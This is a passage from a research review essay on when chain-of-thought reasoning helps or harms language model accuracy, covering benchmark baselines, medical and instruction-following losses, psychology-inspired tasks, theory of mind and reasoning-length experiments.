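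The formula is only approximate. Across the main group of 29 models, long requested answers on MATH-500 were right 38.0 percent of the time, against 46.9 percent for CoT and 17.7 percent for forced answers to the same questions. Many long answers only restated the question, and a judge model found a real reasoning step in 44 to 68 percent of the long answers, depending on the benchmark. On HotpotQA, where models combine facts from several passages, length was a poor sign of reasoning and the correction failed.

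The distortion also differs between models. When Ariel and colleagues switched baselines, the model that gained more from CoT changed in about one in five pairs. The switch also changed the measured effect of demonstrations. Five solved examples that showed no working lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.7 points in the requested baseline and raised it by 2.9 points in the forced one. The examples had nearly stopped the models from reasoning unprompted, cutting the share of long answers from 44 to 4 percent.

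The PaLM results on the prize tasks do not have this problem, because fixed-option scoring gave the model no opportunity to write anything first.

How often a model reasons unprompted depends strongly on the form of the answer. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested six models with their thinking modes off or at the lowest setting. Visible reasoning appeared in about 5 percent of replies to yes-or-no questions, 46 percent for multiple-choice questions and nearly 100 percent for open-ended mathematics. When told to give the answer without any reasoning, the models still reasoned visibly in 62 percent of replies to open-ended questions. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15 points for the models whose thinking could be fully disabled.

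They also gave one model, Qwen3-32B, the same mathematical questions in different forms. It reasoned in 37 percent of its replies when it had to judge a proposed answer, 87 percent when it chose from several options, and 90 percent when it had to produce the answer itself. The form of a question therefore affects how often the model reasons, separately from the subject.

This suggests that the survey's main contrast is real and may be understated. Mathematics benchmarks often require open-ended answers, so their direct-answer scores are the most likely to include reasoning, while many commonsense benchmarks use fixed options. Sprague and colleagues reduced this problem in their own runs by checking that direct replies gave the answer early, but they could not do so for results taken from other papers.

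The problem may also explain some of the difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in the multiple-choice test. Preet and colleagues confirmed that neither model used hidden reasoning tokens when reasoning was off, but counting those tokens would not detect any reasoning in the visible reply. In the tests by Lei and colleagues, GPT-5.4 usually gave only the answer to multiple-choice questions. If Claude Sonnet 4 did not, its baseline would have been higher and its measured gain smaller.

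Forcing a model to answer immediately can overstate the benefit of reasoning, because it can also disrupt the reply. When Lei and colleagues began the reply with "The answer is" and an open answer box, four models' average accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 84 to 33 percent. A strict instruction had lowered it only to 72 percent. Part of the drop came from the disruption, since some models left the box empty or started their working inside it. A baseline that only requests a direct answer can still understate the benefit of reasoning.

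### Right answers that became wrong

CoT may change many answers even when its average gain is near zero. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested MedGemma-4B, Google's medical model, on 4,183 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. CoT turned 750 right answers into wrong ones and 512 wrong answers into right ones, a net loss of 238 questions, or 5.7 percentage points.

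In one example, the model had to say which drug treats acute gout. When it answered directly, it correctly chose colchicine. With CoT, it noted that colchicine works for acute flares, then considered side effects and chose allopurinol, which doctors should not give for an acute attack.

However, the scoring may have caused some of the losses. Replies stopped at 256 tokens, and the scoring program took the first valid letter it found. In one published example, the model discusses option A and reaches the limit while discussing option B, so the program scores the reply as A. The share of A answers rose from 45.9 percent with direct answering to 52.3 percent with CoT, although A was correct only 32.2 percent of the time. The published counts imply accuracies of 54.1 percent with direct answering and 48.4 percent with CoT, whereas the main results give 47.6 and 41.9. The loss is 5.7 points in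 both cases, but the mismatch suggests an error in at least one table.

CoT also lowers other models' scores on tasks other than exam questions. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that 82 of 95 models scored lower with CoT on 87 tasks based on real medical text in nine languages. The tasks included classifying records and extracting diagnoses. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, and the 13 models that improved gained at most 2.2. Rewording the prompts for several of the models did not change the direction of the effect.

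Models that scored lower when answering directly lost more. Part of this may again come from formatting, because many of the tasks require structured output and some models often failed to give a valid response after reasoning. But the losses also grew when the written reasoning mentioned fewer of the medical concepts in the record, which suggests that models sometimes lost track of the text. This is a correlation, and difficult records could have caused both.

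CoT also tends to make models worse at following instructions about the form of a reply. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. CoT lowered the scores of 13 of them. Llama-3-8B fell from 75.2 to 59.0 percent, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed, from 90.6 to 90.2. On ComplexBench, where the requirements depend on one another, CoT lowered every model's score.

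Li and colleagues reviewed the cases where CoT changed the outcome. Reasoning helped models produce valid data formats or include a rare letter a set number of times. It hurt when models planned the content and forgot a simple limit, or added a helpful explanation that broke a rule. While writing the final answer, models also paid less attention to the words that stated the requirements. One recurring error was failing to repeat a text exactly, the ability that the Resisting Correction task tests.

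Using a small classifier to decide when to apply CoT recovered much of the loss, but Llama-3-8B's resulting IFEval score of 69.7 percent was still below its score without CoT. Among the Llama models, the losses had no clear relation to size. The 1B, 3B and 70B models each lost about 8 points and the 8B model lost 16, although these models came from different releases.

### The same model with thinking on and off

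A thinking switch lets researchers compare the same model with and without built-in reasoning, whereas a reasoning model and an ordinary one may also differ in their training. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior?* (2026) compared separately trained models and found that reasoning appeared to damage a conversational quality it calls warm restraint. But when it switched reasoning on and off in 11 models, none became significantly worse with reasoning on, and three improved.

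In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) used such a switch on tasks about the letters in a string. The table shows how often (%) Qwen3.6-27B correctly judged whether a string was a palindrome.

| Demonstrations | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 95.5 | +3.6 |
| One | 89.9 | 81.9 | −8.0 |
| Four | 95.2 | 88.6 | −6.6 |

Thinking helped when the prompt had no demonstrations but hurt when it included them. With four demonstrations, the model recognised 90.8 percent of palindromes with thinking off and 77.3 percent with it on, while rejecting nearly all non-palindromes in both cases. Thinking therefore made the model too ready to answer "no" rather than causing random errors. Every reply had a valid format, which rules out the scoring problem that weakens the medical exam result.

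A second model, Gemma4-31B, scored about the same in both modes on the four easiest tasks, where it had little room to improve. Larni and colleagues point out that the switch can also change the prompt template and the output length, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested commonsense with 100 short puzzles. In one, a boat needs repairs at a dock 100 metres away, and the model must decide whether to walk or sail there. Thinking raised accuracy from 70.7 to 74.0 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 77.3 to 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. It helped both models most on puzzles about social intent, but it lowered GPT-5.4's score on puzzles about negation and exceptions by 13.3 points.

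These results are too imprecise to reveal much about individual categories. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the total of 300 answers per model implies three. With five questions in each category, the drop on negation is a difference of two answers out of 15. The overall benefit also disappears in Tang's Chinese version of the test, where thinking lowered GPT-5.4's score by 5.0 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 3.3. The puzzles show that thinking has little consistent effect on this kind of question, but they are weak evidence for a particular harm.

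### Computation, model size and the prize tasks

CoT uses far more computation than a direct answer, so even a real gain doesn't show that reasoning was the best use of that computation. Sprague and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing CoT with a combination of several direct answers. Sadanandan and Behzadan did something close to that in the medical experiment. They had MedGemma-4B answer 1,000 questions directly with the options in four different orders, then took a majority vote. Accuracy was 49.0 percent, compared with 45.1 percent for a single order. The gain of about 4 points is similar to CoT's in the ReasonLab test, although the models and questions were different.

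For inverse scaling, the survey's larger gap is that it doesn't show how gains vary with model size. A prompt can reverse inverse scaling only if it helps large models more than small ones, which an average gain doesn't show. Ariel and colleagues looked at eight series of models, each from a single developer. On MATH-500, CoT helped the larger models more in seven of the eight series with the requested baseline, but in only four with the forced one. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it did so in six series with the requested baseline and all eight with the forced one. The choice of baseline can therefore determine whether CoT appears to favour larger models, even on ordinary benchmarks.

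In the clinical results of Wu and colleagues, CoT widened the gap between strong and weak models by lowering the weak models' scores more, much as it lowered the average score of the smallest PaLM model. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) found that models with higher general capability made worse forecasts on some kinds of data, and that this inverse trend was stronger among the 11 models that reasoned by default. Those models differ from the others in many ways, so this does not show that reasoning made the trend worse.

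Based on the survey's subject categories, Sig Figs and Repetitive Algebra should have gained most from CoT, but PaLM 540B lost accuracy on both and gained on NeQA, Into the Unknown and Memo Trap. The scoring may explain some of the losses. The gains are easier to reconcile with the survey, because it groups tasks by subject and not by whether they contain a misleading shortcut.

Accuracy on two-option questions depends on t − d, where t is the share of questions on which the model does the true task and d is the share on which it does the distractor task. If an ordinary benchmark has few strong distractors, d is small and CoT can raise accuracy mainly by raising t. The Inverse Scaling Prize selected tasks on which d is large, so CoT can also raise accuracy by lowering d, without any long calculation. So a small average gain across non-mathematical benchmarks is compatible with large gains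 on a few unusual tasks.

The PaLM prompts also included a written explanation of each task, unlike most prompts in later tests. When PaLM was told only to think step by step, its results were weak, which is closer to what one would expect from the survey, although the model often wrote no reasoning then.

Researchers could test this explanation on ordinary benchmarks by finding the questions on which models answering directly tend to choose the same wrong option, then comparing the gain from CoT on these with the gain on other questions of similar difficulty. They would need to select the questions using one set of answers and measure the gain on another, because scores on questions chosen for their low scores tend to rise on a second attempt even without CoT.

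## Experiments on tasks where deliberation harms people

Sorting tasks by subject shows where written reasoning tends to add little, but not where it will do harm. To predict harm, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used findings from psychology in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*. Psychologists have found that people do some tasks worse when they put their thoughts into words. If the cause lies in the task or in the limits of language, CoT should hurt models on the same tasks. If it lies in a human weakness that models don't share, such as a short memory, CoT may be harmless.

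In a study published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, Liu and colleagues chose six kinds of task and, for each, built a larger version of a well-known human experiment for models.

| Task | Human finding | Version for models | Effect of CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar | Putting the reasoning into words lowered accuracy | 4,400 strings, 9 models | Worse in 8 of 9 comparisons |
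| Face recognition | Describing a face made it harder to pick out later | 500 sets of faces, 6 models | Worse in all 6 |
| Labels with exceptions | Explaining the labels slowed learning | 240 lists of vehicles, 3 models | Slower in all 3 |
| Logical inconsistency | Explaining how two statements could both hold made contradictions harder to notice | 3,216 pairs of statements, 6 models | Mixed, with two large gains |
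| Tilting cups | Imagining the movement worked better than verbal thinking | 100 images, 5 models | No significant change |
| Choosing an apartment | People who deliberated chose worse than people who were busy with something else | 300 sets of apartments, 4 models | Mostly better |

The team capped direct answers at ten tokens, which left no room for the unprompted reasoning that Ariel and colleagues measured.

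The next table shows scores on the first three tasks. The grammar and face columns show percent accuracy, and guessing would score 50% on grammar and 20% on faces. The last two columns show how many passes through a list the model needed to learn every label, so lower is better.

| Model | Grammar, direct | Grammar, CoT | Faces, direct | Faces, CoT | Passes, direct | Passes, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
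| GPT-4o | 87.5 | 64.4 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 | 62.7 | 44.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 | 67.7 | 97.8 | 94.8 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 54.6 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9 | 57.1 | – | – | – | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5 | 58.3 | – | – | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7 | 57.9 | – | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 51.5 | – | – | – | – |
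| InternVL2 76B | – | – | 15.8 | 13.8 | – | – |
| InternVL2 26B | – | – | 9.2 | 6.0 | – | – |

### Judging strings from an artificial grammar

An artificial grammar is a small network of points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. The letters along any path from start to finish form a string that belongs to the grammar. People who have studied such strings can often tell whether a new one fits, although they can't say how they know.

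Liu and colleagues generated 100 grammars. For each one, they gave the model 15 strings and asked it to judge whether 44 new ones belonged to the grammar. Half did, and the other half were valid strings with one letter changed.

In one problem, the examples were FDMQUQC, FDQMUMR, DZGBDMR, DGUMQQR, DGUMUMR, FDXDC, FDMUXDC, DGUMQR, FDQXDC, DGBDC, FDMQQR, DGQQR, DZZGR, DGQQUC and FDMUMR. The new string, DGBDQC, belongs with them, but GPT-4o rejected it because it has six letters and wrote that all the examples have seven. Only six of the 15 examples have seven letters, and five have six.

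GPT-4o's rule is easy to state, but it doesn't account for which letters follow which. Every pair of adjacent letters in the new string appears in the examples: DG, GB and BD in DGBDC, DQ in FDQXDC, and QC in FDMQUQC. Changing one letter of a valid string will often create a pair that appears in none of the examples, so a model that has learned the common pairs can judge new strings fairly well without stating a rule.

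A model could also write down the letter pairs, so the pattern can be put into words. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to use letter pairs, it scored 68.4 percent on a subset of 440 problems, compared with 94.0 percent on the same problems when it answered directly.

The largest loss in the paper, 36.3 points, is the gap between GPT-4o's direct answers and those of o1-preview, an early reasoning model that scored 57.7 percent on the same 440 problems. The two models differ in more than reasoning, so this gap doesn't isolate its effect. In a better comparison, also on 440 problems, GPT-4o fell from 94.0 percent with direct answers to 62.5 percent with CoT. On the full set it lost 23.1 points.

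The evidence from other models is weaker. Their scores fell by between 2 and 9 points, except for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, which rose by 1.8. Several models were close to chance without chain-of-thought, so their scores could not fall much. GPT-4o's loss, though, persisted at other sampling settings and with simpler grammars. It disappeared only when the grammar was so simple that the model scored 100 percent with or without chain-of-thought.

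### Recognising faces

In the original face experiment, participants watched a 30-second video of a bank robbery. After 20 minutes on another task, some spent five minutes writing a description of the robber's face while others did something unrelated. Everyone then tried to identify the robber among eight people who fitted the same description. Those who had written a description were right 38 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the others.

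Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing. The usual explanation, which Liu and colleagues repeat, is that people recognise a face by how its parts are arranged but describe it one feature at a time. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that replications found a much smaller effect when the description immediately followed the video, and an effect nearly as large as the original when they used the original timing.

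Accuracy fell in all six models with chain-of-thought prompting, although the two InternVL2 models scored below chance both with and without it because they often replied that every image showed the same person. Fading memory can't explain the drop, because the models received the photograph and five candidates in a single prompt, with no delay, and could refer to all the images while writing.

In one mistake that resembles the human error, GPT-4o noted that two pictures shared an ear shape and a hairstyle, and chose the wrong person. But a further test by Liu and colleagues is hard to reconcile with verbal overshadowing. In the main test, all the candidates matched on seven attributes, such as age group and hair colour. In an easier version with 100 problems, the candidates had different descriptions, so describing them in words should have helped. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy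 instead fell from 61 to 32 percent, more than twice the loss in the main test.

The model may have relied more on its own text than on the images, whether or not words could describe the faces. Newer models show signs of this. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) found that models check the image less as their reasoning goes on, while reflection on the text peaks midway through. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) placed false claims about an image in models' reasoning traces. Models were less likely to check a claim when the trace presented it as something they had already seen. One of them, Gemma-4-26B, reliably checked its own reasoning but was more easily misled by false claims in the user's prompt.

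### Learning labels that have exceptions

In the third task, the model sorts ten vehicles into class A or class B, one at a time, and learns after each guess whether it was right. It repeats the list until it gets all ten right in one pass, up to a limit of 15 passes. Most vehicles follow a pattern based on climate. Those that drive on glaciers or have heavy insulation usually belong to one class, and those that drive in jungles usually belong to the other, but two of the ten break the pattern. Each vehicle also has its own licence plate, so a model that looks up the plate in the earlier feedback can get everything right on the second pass.

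People who explain the labels tend to look for a general rule and learn more slowly. With CoT, GPT-4o levelled off at about eight correct labels out of ten, which is what the climate rule gives. CoT helped only on the first pass, when the model had no earlier labels to look up.

When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to focus on the plate and check whether it had appeared before, the model finished on the second pass in all 15 trials, with and without CoT. The model could therefore use the plates, but without the instruction its written reasoning had led it to focus on the wrong information.

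A preference for general rules doesn't fully explain this. In another version, the team replaced the plates with a plate type, 0 or 1, that matched the class perfectly, giving a simpler and more accurate rule than climate. With CoT, the model still failed to finish within seven passes in 29 of 30 trials, whereas it needed fewer than two passes on average when answering directly. It may have relied on climate because climate sounds like a sensible reason for a classification, while a plate type looks arbitrary.

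Prompt length is another possible cause. The model's earlier replies stayed in the conversation, so with CoT the correct labels were scattered among as many as 150 explanations. Deleting the explanations from the history but keeping the labels would test this.

### Where the parallel with people failed

The other three tasks gave mixed results. The table shows accuracy in percent. Accuracy on the logic task is an average over three sets of statement pairs, weighted by size, and accuracy on the apartment task is an average over three levels of difficulty.

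| Model | Logic, direct | Logic, CoT | Cups, direct | Cups, CoT | Apartments, direct | Apartments, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 92.8 | 38 | 40 | 61.3 | 62.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.6 | 67.9 | 42 | 38 | 64.3 | 76.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 63.7 | 58.3 | 42 | 38 | 54.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.6 | 66.0 | 35 | 36 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.1 | 80.9 | – | – | 43.0 | 10.3 |
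| InternVL2 76B | – | – | 39 | 31 | – | – |

In the logic task, the first statement has the form "If A, then it is always the case that B". The second is either "A, but it is not the case that B", which contradicts the first, or "It is not the case that B", which is consistent with it. Liu and colleagues argue that the human participants had no training in logic, whereas models have seen many logic problems and can apply what they learned when they write out their reasoning. That fits the gains of GPT-4o and Llama, but Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus lost about 5 points each, even though they had presumably seen such problems too.

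The cup task shows two glasses of different shapes, one containing water. The model must choose how full the empty one should be so that both would start to pour at the same angle. People do better when they imagine tilting the glasses than when they reason in words. "Mind Your Step (by Step)" argues that models lack motor experience, so answering directly gives them no such advantage for step-by-step reasoning to remove. With 100 problems per model, the test could have missed a moderate benefit or harm from step-by-step reasoning.

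In the human apartment experiment, participants saw 48 statements for a few seconds each and had to choose the best of four apartments from memory. Models could reread everything in their prompt, which also stated how much the tenant would like or dislike each feature. This turned the choice into adding up 80 numbers per apartment. CoT usually helps with arithmetic, so it was likely to improve the models' choices regardless of how deliberation affects people. Llama was the exception because it often failed to name any apartment after reasoning.

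Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their changes to the tasks, not just differences between models and people, may explain why these effects didn't carry over.

### Stated rules and implicit patterns

Two of the three tasks where CoT hurt performance require the model to learn a pattern from examples in the prompt. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability in 16 models on nine datasets with 8,594 problems. Each prompt contained 2 to 14 input-output pairs that followed one rule, and the model had to give the output for a new input. Four of the datasets were grid or matrix puzzles, four involved translation into or out of invented languages, and one used lists of numbers. The examples contained no written reasoning.

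Direct answering scored about 30 percent on average and CoT about 25. The gap grew as the researchers added examples. It was widest on the symbolic puzzles, although symbolic tasks had gained the most from CoT in the survey of published results. The survey's tasks, such as sorting words, usually require a model only to carry out a known procedure, while these puzzles require it to find the procedure first.

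Zheng and colleagues proposed that the written reasoning separates the examples from the answer and makes the pattern harder to use. To test this, they had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this dummy text got longer. They also placed each model's own reasoning before the examples, so that the examples were again close to the answer. Accuracy was then higher than with ordinary CoT but still lower than with direct answering.

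Distance is therefore only part of the problem. On two datasets, models even did better after reciting dummy text than after reasoning, although the dummy text was longer, so the content of the reasoning must have done some harm.

To find out what was wrong with chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, the researchers tested separately whether models could state the rule behind the examples and whether they could apply the correct rule when given it. Models were worse at finding rules than at applying them. On MiniSCAN, one of the invented-language datasets, they completed both steps on only 5.3 percent of problems but answered 16.7 percent correctly with CoT, so many correct answers followed an incorrect rule.

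Zheng and colleagues conclude that a CoT answer draws on both the rule stated in the text, which is often wrong, and an implicit use of the pattern, similar to the one behind a direct answer. They also conclude that the inserted text weakens this implicit use. As evidence, they report that among correct CoT answers for which only one source worked, cases with a right direct answer and a wrong stated rule outnumbered the reverse by 7.5 to 1 on the number lists and 3.6 to 1 on MiniSCAN.

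These ratios are weaker evidence than the dummy-text experiment, which changed the distance directly. The direct answers came from separate runs, so they show that the model could get the answer that way, but not that it did so while reasoning. Running the dummy-text experiment on Liu and colleagues' letter strings would show how much of GPT-4o's loss came from distance and how much from false rules like the one about seven letters.

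Longer reasoning did not solve the problem. On three of the datasets, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8 percent, about the same as DeepSeek-V3 answering directly (26.5 percent), while using more than twelve times as many tokens. Two other reasoning models, o1-mini and QwQ-32B, scored 18.7 and 13.5 percent.

A reasoning model may also do better when the rule is easy to state. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) gave GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini three classic experiments with artificial languages. In the first, the models read short passages with nine invented nouns, some with plurals ending in "-ka" and the others with irregular plurals. The table shows how often, as a percentage, the models and human adults then used "-ka" for new nouns.

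| Nouns that take "-ka" | Adults | o3-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of nine | 65.0 | 75.6 | 41.7 |
| Three of nine | 51.7 | 56.7 | 5.0 |

The reasoning model behaved more like the adults. When asked afterwards how it had chosen, it identified "-ka" as the regular ending in 17 of 30 runs, while GPT-4o never did.

The second experiment required the models to judge whether new sentences followed the word order and word pairings of 24 examples. Neither model accepted any ungrammatical sentences, but GPT-4o accepted about 60 percent of the grammatical ones and o3-mini almost none. Since half of the test sentences were grammatical, GPT-4o was about 80 percent accurate and o3-mini about 50 percent. o3-mini, the reasoning model, had compared each sentence with the examples and rejected anything that wasn't an exact match. This method would have solved the vehicle task, but it can't identify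 grammatical sentences that aren't among the examples.

In the third experiment, on syntax, both models resembled people, so the three experiments together show no general disadvantage for reasoning. They also compare two different models over few runs, with o3-mini at its low reasoning setting.

### Reasoning about other people's beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want or intend. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on three theory-of-mind benchmarks. HiToM tests whether a model can work out where one character thinks another thinks an object is, with up to four levels of belief. ToMATO is based on conversations, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states. The most informative results come from the two models whose reasoning can be switched on or off.

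| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 55.8 | 48.1 | 58.6 | 68.0 |
| ToMATO | 70.5 | 64.8 | 73.2 | 71.4 |
| ToMBench | 67.4 | 72.9 | 75.4 | 77.5 |

Reasoning lowered accuracy in three of the six comparisons. On HiToM, it hurt the smaller model and helped the larger one, widening the gap between them from 3 points to 20. Ordinary CoT prompting raised HiToM accuracy from 66.5 to 72.3 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and from 52.5 to 64.7 percent for Qwen3-32B with reasoning off.

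Gong and colleagues conclude that moderate reasoning helps on these tasks but long reasoning hurts. On HiToM, o3 scored 83.8 percent at its lowest effort setting and 69.3 percent at its highest. When the team stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made the model answer, its score rose from 48.1 to 70.6 percent.

But the experiment also limited output to 2,048 tokens where the model allowed it. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster in replies of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly the length of 2,048 tokens, so many of these replies may have been cut off before reaching an answer. The limit could also explain why more effort lowered o3's score and why forcing an early answer helped Qwen3-8B.

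The researchers also found that reasoning models did better without answer options. Removing the options raised DeepSeek-R1's score on HiToM from 54.9 to 69.1 percent, while the score of Qwen3-8B with reasoning off fell from 55.7 to 51.0. They suggest that reasoning models search for a justification for one of the options instead of working out what each character believes. Shorter traces might produce the same improvement if many of the original replies were cut off.

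Gong and colleagues did not select these tasks on the basis that deliberation harms people's performance on them. Their results are relevant to when reasoning hurts models, but their experiments don't test whether human failures predict those cases.

### Puzzles where deliberation helps people

By the same analogy, chain-of-thought prompting should help models on tasks where deliberation helps people. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) used puzzles from the cognitive reflection test, which have an obvious but wrong answer. In one, a potato and a camera together cost $1.40, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. Many people say the camera costs 40 cents, but the right answer is 20 cents. People who spend longer on such questions are more likely to get them right.

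The team wrote 150 new puzzles and sorted the answers into correct, intuitive and other. When text-davinci-003 answered directly, 5 percent of its answers were correct and 80 percent were intuitive. Adding the sentence "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" raised the correct share to 28 percent and lowered the intuitive share to 29 percent.

This scoring separates avoiding the intuitive answer from solving the problem, which accuracy alone combines. CoT helped more with avoiding the intuitive answer, lowering the share of such answers by 51 percentage points but raising the share of correct ones by only 23. The other 28 points became errors of other kinds, because the model often set up or solved the algebra incorrectly.

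Scale had an effect here similar to its effect on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. The smallest models rarely gave the intuitive answer, because they mostly did not understand the puzzle. The share of intuitive answers rose to 21 percent in GPT-3 Curie and to between 70 and 90 percent in the largest GPT-3 models. It then fell to 15 percent in ChatGPT-3.5 and to zero in ChatGPT-4, which solved 96 percent of the puzzles.

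The two ChatGPT models usually wrote out their reasoning without being asked. When Hagendorff and colleagues told them to give only the shortest possible answer, ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell from 95 to 88 percent, and ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly. Most of the improvement over GPT-3 therefore didn't depend on written steps. OpenAI had changed the training as well as the scale, so these results don't isolate the effect of scale.

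### How well human failures predict model failures

Liu and colleagues tested their method by comparing their 50 results from the six psychological tasks with results from the survey by Sprague and colleagues. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from 378 of the survey's comparisons of CoT with direct answering. No sample had a larger average loss from CoT than the psychological tasks, and only 11 had at least as many comparisons in which CoT did worse.

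This result shows that the six tasks were less favourable to CoT than the survey's benchmarks, but not that CoT was harmful on them overall. Across the 47 comparisons with published accuracies, CoT lowered accuracy in 27, and the average loss across all 47 was only 0.3 percentage points. Without Llama's results on the apartment task, where the model often gave no answer, CoT raised accuracy by an average of 1.9 points. The survey includes many mathematical benchmarks on which CoT helps a lot, so even an average effect near zero is low by comparison. The test also treats the 50 comparisons as independent, although they come from only six tasks.

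The human findings are a good way to find tasks where chain-of-thought prompting might harm models, but three successes out of six are too few to estimate how often this works. Liu and colleagues argue that the split is to be expected, because effects caused by language or by a preference for simple rules should carry over to models, while effects caused by human memory or a lack of training should not. This argument is stronger evidence if they made it before they saw the results. The easier face test and the plate-type test both cast doubt on whether their explanations hold within each task.

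In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) used the same idea to predict that if reasoning disrupts learned statistical patterns, it should weaken a model's automatic associations, such as linking men's names with careers and women's with family. They tested 15 stereotypes, 50 times each, on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means every choice fits the stereotype. Reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's average from 0.59 to 0.18, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B barely changed. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 0.41 and o3 averaged 0.13, though this again compares two different models.

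They then repeated the experiment with neutral words that tend to appear in good or bad contexts, such as "cause", which often comes before words like "damage". Reasoning produced no similar reduction, so it does not seem to weaken statistical associations in general. Training against social bias may explain the first result, since reasoning gives a model a chance to identify a stereotype.

Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated their six tasks on the models of late 2026. Current models may do better, because they can list letter pairs or look up a licence plate in their reasoning. Related problems persist, such as Qwen3.6-27B's losses on palindromes and multimodal models relying on their own text over an image. Flagship models always reason, so repeating the original comparison would require open-weight models whose reasoning can be turned off.

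## Experiments that vary the length of reasoning

A reasoning model may write anywhere from a few dozen tokens to many thousands before it answers, so researchers can compare longer reasoning with shorter reasoning, as well as with none. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues set out to build tasks on which accuracy falls as the reasoning gets longer. They tested nine reasoning models: three versions of Anthropic's Claude, three of OpenAI's o-series, and the open-weight models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

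They varied the length in three ways:

- Controlled: the prompt gives a budget of thinking tokens, orders the model to use all of it, and adds a keyword such as "think harder" or "ultrathink". The OpenAI models have low, medium and high settings instead. For the other models, the researchers also ran a condition with thinking switched off.
- Natural: the prompt asks for a step-by-step analysis and mentions no budget. The researchers collect five answers to each question, rank them from the shortest trace to the longest, and calculate accuracy at each rank across all questions.
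- Cautioned: the prompt gives a budget but adds that the model need not use all of it.

In the controlled setup, larger budgets did produce longer traces, although the models followed the requested numbers only loosely.

### Counting, grades and logic puzzles

The simplest task is to count two things. The prompt begins with a sentence such as "You have an apple and an orange", continues with one to five distractors, and ends by asking how many fruits there are. The distractors are statements about probabilities in one version and snippets of Python code in the other.

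With mathematical distractors, Claude Opus 4 was right nearly 100 percent of the time with little or no reasoning, and 85 to 90 percent of the time with long reasoning. DeepSeek R1 fell from 70 to 30 percent with five distractors, but only in the natural setup. With Python distractors and controlled budgets, Opus 4 dropped to about 80 percent, while the three OpenAI models improved as they reasoned more. In the traces that went wrong, models often considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant numbers. Distractors about philosophy or cognitive biases lowered accuracy by at most about two points, so distractors seem to do harm mainly when they look like material for a calculation.

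Gema and colleagues suspected that models also react to a question's resemblance to a familiar problem. They wrote questions that resemble famous paradoxes. One gives the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Opus 4 and R1 again did worse with longer reasoning. OpenAI's o3 did better when the prompt contained more distractors, presumably because the distractors hid the resemblance to the paradox.

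The answer to every question in the main counting task is 2. A model that always replies "2" would score 100 percent without reading the distractors, and any reasoning could only lower its score. This hardly affects the conclusion that long reasoning caused Opus 4's errors, since the model can clearly count to two. But its near-perfect starting accuracy is weak evidence of how well it handles distraction when it answers directly.

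In the second task, the model predicts a student's grade from 0 to 10 using details such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Study hours have a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades, and the other features matter much less. Without examples, Opus 4 relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress as its reasoning got longer, so its errors grew. When the prompt included 8 or 16 students with their grades, reasoning length no longer affected accuracy, except for o3-mini. The models used the examples to find similar students, which was a firmer basis for prediction than plausible assumptions about stress.

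The third task is a set of 200 logic puzzles from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, in which the model must use a list of clues to work out who has which property. The table shows how many of the nine models got better or worse with longer reasoning on each task. Gema and colleagues counted a model as better or worse only if its score changed by more than 2 percentage points (or the size of its grade error by more than 0.05) and the confidence intervals did not overlap. The remaining models had flat or noisy curves.

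| Task | Controlled: worse | Controlled: better | Natural: worse | Natural: better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, mathematical distractors | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Counting, Python distractors | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Grades, no examples | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
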